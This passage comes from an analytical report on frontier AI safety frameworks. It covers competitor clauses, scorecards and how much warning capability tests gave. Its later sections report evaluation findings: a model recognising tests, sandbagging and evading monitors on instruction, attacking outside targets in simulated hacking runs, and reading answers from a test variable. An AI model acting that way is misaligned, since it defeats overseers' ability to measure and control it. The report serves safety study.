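So all three companies could keep using the model internally, and none would have to delay the release just because its experts were unsure. In 2025, all three added safeguards in roughly this situation. Anthropic had a written rule requiring them, and Google described its response as company policy, but neither company's current framework includes such a rule. The EU Code adds some pressure, because all three have signed it and would have to justify the release to the AI Office, with a safety margin for uncertainty.

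### When a rival is less careful

A competitor clause lets a developer relax or adjust its protections because comparable models elsewhere have weaker ones. Google and OpenAI consider rival models when deciding which protections are enough, not when rating how dangerous a model's abilities are. For the danger rating, Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI measures it against the tools available in 2021. Microsoft, by contrast, lets current rival models affect the danger rating itself.

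| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals can affect | Whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, and how much security is needed | Whether Anthropic must delay, and its case for proceeding | The level of safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Minimum protection | None stated | None tied to a careless rival | More than the rival has |
| Public acknowledgement | Not required | In the Risk Report, if industry-wide risk is high and the comparison affects the decision | Required |

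Google DeepMind treats rivals' safeguards as one factor among several in its decisions. It says, for example, that if another company's model is at the same capability level and has less effective protections, Google's own release would be "less likely to materially increase risk". Google may also accept weaker security than it recommends if similar public models have weaker security. Its reviewers could give rivals little weight, but Google does not have to reveal how much weight rivals received.

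OpenAI sets more conditions. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own requirements only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

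OpenAI's announcement of the policy described the clause as applying when a rival releases a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a rival that has only developed one. An unreleased model gives the public no new way to cause harm, so the condition about overall risk should normally stop OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards in that case. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

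Anthropic promises to delay a model only when the company is clearly ahead or when every relevant rival has stronger protections. If a single rival adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to catch up, though it will not necessarily delay a model. This second promise could spread good ideas between companies.

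Anthropic's promise to delay when ahead may already be relevant. It covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", and the November filing that Zinner quotes relied on expected future models. But Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor would soon develop a comparable model. Such evidence would be hard to find, because OpenAI and Google were releasing strong new models the same autumn.

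The case for these clauses rests on marginal risk, the harm that one more model adds. If an attacker can already get complete instructions from a popular model, blocking the same answers elsewhere may prevent little harm while inconveniencing legitimate biologists. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally also supports these clauses.

However, several companies can each use this argument correctly and still produce a bad result together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers using one unguarded model cause 50 expected deaths a year. Four other companies consider dropping their safeguards, and each would add only 2 expected deaths a year because attackers already have the first model. If all four drop their safeguards, the total rises to 58.

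Now suppose the first company restores its safeguards. Deaths fall only to 56, because attackers switch to another model. Each remaining company can still say that protecting its own model would save just 2 lives, although protecting all of them would prevent nearly all 56 deaths. OpenAI's minimum would not fully solve this problem, because each company could stay slightly better than the worst while the overall standard remained low.

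Marginal risk is also difficult to measure. A second model may help an attacker with a step that the first gets wrong, and it may reach people who would never have used the first. A developer that wants to rely on a rival's weak safeguards also has to test them, and the rival may improve them at any time.

OpenAI's clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025), but its wording is the best of the three because it commits the company to an announcement and a minimum, which outsiders can check. Anthropic's rule that the board and the Trust must approve decisions based largely on marginal risk is also useful. Google could adopt either idea and still consider rivals.

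Anthropic's 2026 rewrite divided even sympathetic observers on this question. GovAI preferred that a company be honest about its constraints rather than make promises it would not keep, but worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The three companies are more willing to stop together than alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. But these proposals require several leading companies, including some in the United States and China, to stop at the same time under terms others can verify, and no company has promised to stop first.

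### Two outside scorecards

METR and the Future of Life Institute have compared the frameworks in different ways. In December 2025, METR checked twelve companies' policies for nine common elements. All twelve described deployment protections, and eleven covered the security of model weights. Nine had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

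According to METR's count, Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA departed from the usual design by having no capability thresholds. Cohere and NVIDIA also covered harms such as unlawful discrimination, which the three leading frameworks do not treat as severe risks. The count does not measure how strong a promise is. METR counts a policy as having a rule for halting development even if the rule has exceptions.

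Some of METR's count is also out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework and version 3.0 of Google's, and both companies have since replaced them. Meta, one of the eight developers with conditions for halting development, has since softened its response to critical risk.

The Future of Life Institute also judges quality. Seven AI researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the results on the US grade scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Anthropic came first overall with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

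The overall score includes matters such as watermarking and user privacy, so the separate grade for safety frameworks is more useful here. It covers how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Anthropic got a B−, OpenAI a C+, Google a C and Meta a C−. xAI got a D, Alibaba and Z.ai a D−, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

The small gaps between the top grades deserve little weight. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed that Anthropic's framework was better or disagreed sharply. The grades also predate OpenAI's stricter rules for training and xAI's current framework.

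In their written comments, which are more informative, the reviewers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of weakening or abandoning promises to pause unilaterally, and say this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The accusation fits Anthropic well, because it replaced an unconditional promise with conditional ones. It fits OpenAI less well, because version 2 of its framework still requires a halt at the Critical level until safeguards exist, and OpenAI paused some training two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

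The institute recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and that Google appoint an executive risk officer and make clear who can halt a release. It wants Anthropic to restore its promise to pause and replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. The companies could fairly quickly change who makes decisions, but setting good numerical thresholds would be harder, as Anthropic found with its fixed safety buffer.

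## How much warning the tests gave

An early-warning test is useful only if it gives a developer enough time to prepare. The table shows the lead time in cases from 2025 and 2026, measured from the first warning to the day the company declared that a model had reached a threshold or began treating it as though it had.

| Case | First warning | Reached, or treated as reached | Protections in place | Lead time |
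|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology (Claude Opus 4) | February 2025, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 22 May 2025, as a precaution | 22 May 2025 | About 3 months |
| Google, cyber (Gemini 2.5 Pro and later) | First half of 2025 | Not reached as of February 2026 | By November 2025, perhaps earlier | At least 7 months, still open |
| OpenAI, biology (ChatGPT agent) | 18 June 2025 | 17 July 2025, as a precaution | 17 July 2025 | 29 days |
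| Google, CBRN (Gemini 2.5 Deep Think) | 1 August 2025 | Not ruled out on 1 August; ruled out by November | At release | None |
| OpenAI, High cyber (GPT-5.3-Codex) | December 2025 | 5 February 2026, as a precaution | 5 February 2026, though critics dispute whether they were complete | About 2 months |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber (Astra) | 7 August 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 28 August for the main training run, 3 September for release | 25 days |
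| Anthropic, automated research | 26 October 2026 | 10 November 2026, by expectation | No fixed set | 15 days |

In the five cases where a warning came before such a decision, the median lead time was 29 days, far less than it takes to build good safeguards. OpenAI had worked on its biology protections for more than a year before it needed them, and Anthropic began preparing its own after testing Sonnet 3.7. Both companies were ready because they had acted on a trend across several models, and the public notices came near the end of that work. OpenAI had not started early on safeguards for Astra and had to design them while much of the work on the model was on hold.

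### What the dates leave uncertain

Some of the first warnings are hard to date. Fortune noted that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, so outsiders cannot tell whether the cyber alert came before or after the launch. The February date for Anthropic is when it released Sonnet 3.7, and its staff must have seen the test results earlier. By contrast, OpenAI published its doubts about Astra within a day.

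A bigger problem is that the dates record when someone decided that a model had a dangerous ability, and the model may have had it long before. If ChatGPT agent was High, o3 may have been too, and o3 came out in April 2025, two months before the June notice. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the automated research threshold by 15 July 2026, more than three months before Anthropic first warned investors. A decision may also have come before the ability did, since none of the precautionary ratings established that a model had crossed a threshold.

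For Astra, the 25 days overstate the useful warning, because staff were already working on the model when OpenAI had doubts. The tests therefore have a better record on misuse by customers than on danger inside the company. OpenAI and Anthropic had their biology protections ready when customers first got the models, but the Hugging Face break-in happened before any Critical warning.

### Why warnings come late

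Weak elicitation can hide much of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In the first published results, GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws in software. With better scaffolding, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

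Refusals caused a similar problem with Astra in 2026. OpenAI gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions on the practical know-how behind biological threats, with an indicative threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.3%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two scores, so the test didn't establish whether it had reached the threshold. OpenAI used the higher score, which is the right choice for an early warning.

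People may also get less out of a model than it can offer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models alone often did better than the novices using them, even though the novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. An uplift trial with ordinary volunteers can therefore understate what a more skilful user would achieve.

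Saturation is a different problem. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests for High biology capability, but OpenAI thinks models may have saturated two of those three and is considering retiring them. It has already retired both tests it used for High cyber capability.

Replacing the tests also creates uncertainty. For Critical biology capability, OpenAI introduced three new tests based on unpublished laboratory data and set provisional thresholds, drawing partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short of all of them. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody has yet seen a model cross these thresholds, so nobody knows whether they are set at the right level. Tests can also have less obvious design flaws. In one test that OpenAI retired, some versions of the model worked out how many answers were correct from a variable name in the test environment.

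Models also increasingly recognize tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation. Astra's written reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research ran Astra through six scenarios designed to reveal deception and sabotage, and found such remarks in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. It concluded that the low rate of misbehaviour it saw was not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

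OpenAI partly addressed this by leaving out every coding task in which either model voiced suspicion. Astra still did about 57% fewer seriously misaligned things than Sol. But this excludes only tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion, and Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without any written reasoning, Astra could solve half of maths problems rated at 30.9 minutes of work, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute thought Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure.

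Those findings concern a model's behavior. In tests of dangerous abilities, the similar worry is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag and hide it, Astra was much better than Sol at evading the monitors. OpenAI did not report that Astra had sandbagged unprompted, but it concluded that it probably could not catch a model that tried. An inability argument for a model like Astra therefore needs a reason other than monitoring to trust the model's low scores.

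Finally, ability can rise sharply between releases. Particle News reported that OpenAI's score on its internal hacking puzzles rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. At that rate, about 16 points a month, a safety buffer of 24 points would have lasted six weeks. Some of the jump probably reflects the choice of model, since the second one specialized in coding, but attackers can also use the coding model.

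Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute distinguish two ways a buffer can fail. The dangerous ability may arrive before the next scheduled test, or without the easier abilities that should have come first. So far the public cases look like the first kind. Astra's exploits, for example, followed months of rising scores and a High rating for earlier models. Barnett and Thiergart argue that more thorough testing cannot remove the second danger, and a handful of cases with visible signs does not refute that.

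### Why warnings come early

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a check on the biology alarms of 2025. Some of the novices in the trial could use Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just put under ASL-3 protections, as well as o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models. They were no more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks than novices who had only the internet.

Those tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. Nobody gave the participants a protocol, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but only nine of the 153 participants did.

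With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it is fairly good evidence against a dramatic effect but weak evidence against a moderate one. Several secondary results favoured the AI group, which was ahead on 21 of the 22 steps tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, against 62.5% of those without. The difference was statistically significant, although leaving out people who dropped out can make the two groups less comparable.

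The trial provides little direct evidence about newer models. GPT-5 became available to participants only on 7 August, two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems make fewer of the DNA-sequence errors that held people back, and they warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. But better benchmark scores alone do not show that the gap has closed, because the models in the trial already had impressive scores. OpenAI still rated Astra High in biology as a precaution in September 2026, and acknowledged that further laboratory studies might change its conclusion.

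The trial also did not test well-trained users. Everyone received four hours of general instruction in using language models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Participants who used the models more were no better at growing cells, which suggests that extra use alone is not enough. But these participants were all novices, and someone who can spot a wrong answer and knows what to ask next might get much more from the same model. Because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, it could not measure how AI changes a novice's chance of completing a whole project.

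If the ASL-3 decision was about the average novice in 2025, it probably came early. It was still reasonable, because the trial had not begun when Anthropic released Opus 4. A developer that insisted on this evidence would have waited almost nine months for a paper that did not rule out a moderate effect.

Early warnings do have a cost, both for the legitimate biologists whose questions the filters block and for the credibility of later alarms.

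### What faster progress does to the buffer

In the earlier example, with a capability threshold of 80 points and a test every six months, the alert falls from 46 to 22 if progress doubles to 8 points a month. METR's estimate for Anthropic's models makes this a realistic case to plan for. Testing every three months would raise the alert back to 46, but a developer that also needs two months to build safeguards would have to set it 16 points lower.

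| Time between tests | Alert at 4 points a month | Alert at 8 points a month | Alert at 8 points a month, with two months to build safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 46 | 22 | 6 |
| Three months | 58 | 46 | 30 |
| One month | 66 | 62 | 46 |

An alert at 6 points would go off for almost any model, so it would give the developer no information. Monthly tests solve much of the problem, but the interval between them still uses up 8 points, and the time needed to build safeguards uses up 16. The developer would gain more from having safeguards ready than from testing every fortnight.

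### Ways to get more warning

The least informative tests are the easiest to run often, because automated comparisons take days while a trial like Hong and colleagues' takes months. Anthropic found even a three-month interval too short for good tests. A sensible compromise is to run the quick tests often and the slow studies on a schedule that isn't tied to a particular release. The quick tests need regular replacement because they saturate first.

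Forecasts could give more notice than any test of an existing model. OpenAI's June 2025 notice was a forecast, and the company acted on it within a month, though it also decided whether the forecast had come true. Independent forecasts can be badly wrong. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the predictions overestimated the AI group's success about fivefold. Overestimates lead to early preparation, which is tolerable, but a forecast is a much weaker basis for delaying safeguards.

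Testing during training would have helped most with Astra, because the danger began before release. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers who track how well an unfinished model predicts scientific text, or who give partial credit on hard tasks to detect progress before the first complete success. An unfinished model may fail tests that it would pass after fine-tuning, and the Forum says extrapolating from early versions is difficult. Even so, a sharp break from the pattern of earlier models is a good reason to pause and investigate. The developer must secure the test environment before testing, since a cyber test can itself cause an incident.

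Outside testers can find what a company's own tests miss. In OpenAI's decoy test, Astra never attacked a forbidden target. The UK AI Security Institute then put the model in simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real setting. Still, these attacks make the absence of attacks in OpenAI's test look much less conclusive.

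Outside testers rarely get much time. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and the institute could not finish its tests of how easily the model's actions could evade monitoring. Testing just before a release can improve a company's judgement of the model, but it adds almost no warning time. Outsiders would need access during training to give earlier warning.

The remaining option is to apply protections by default, before any test shows they are needed. Google DeepMind (2025) says it already applies safety and security mitigations before its models reach a CCL. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers give a model a limited release, with safeguards strong enough for the whole range of abilities it might have, while they finish assessing it. This makes a late warning much less harmful. It also makes an early one less disruptive, because the company does not have to change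 course each time a result is ambiguous.

Default protections have drawbacks. OpenAI's new monitoring uses extra computing power, and strict filters will keep interfering with legitimate work unless developers adjust them as evidence comes in. Developers can also apply by default only the protections they have already built. This suits biology, where they can reuse one model's refusals and classifiers for the next. It helps much less with automated research, where they would need to know years ahead what to build.
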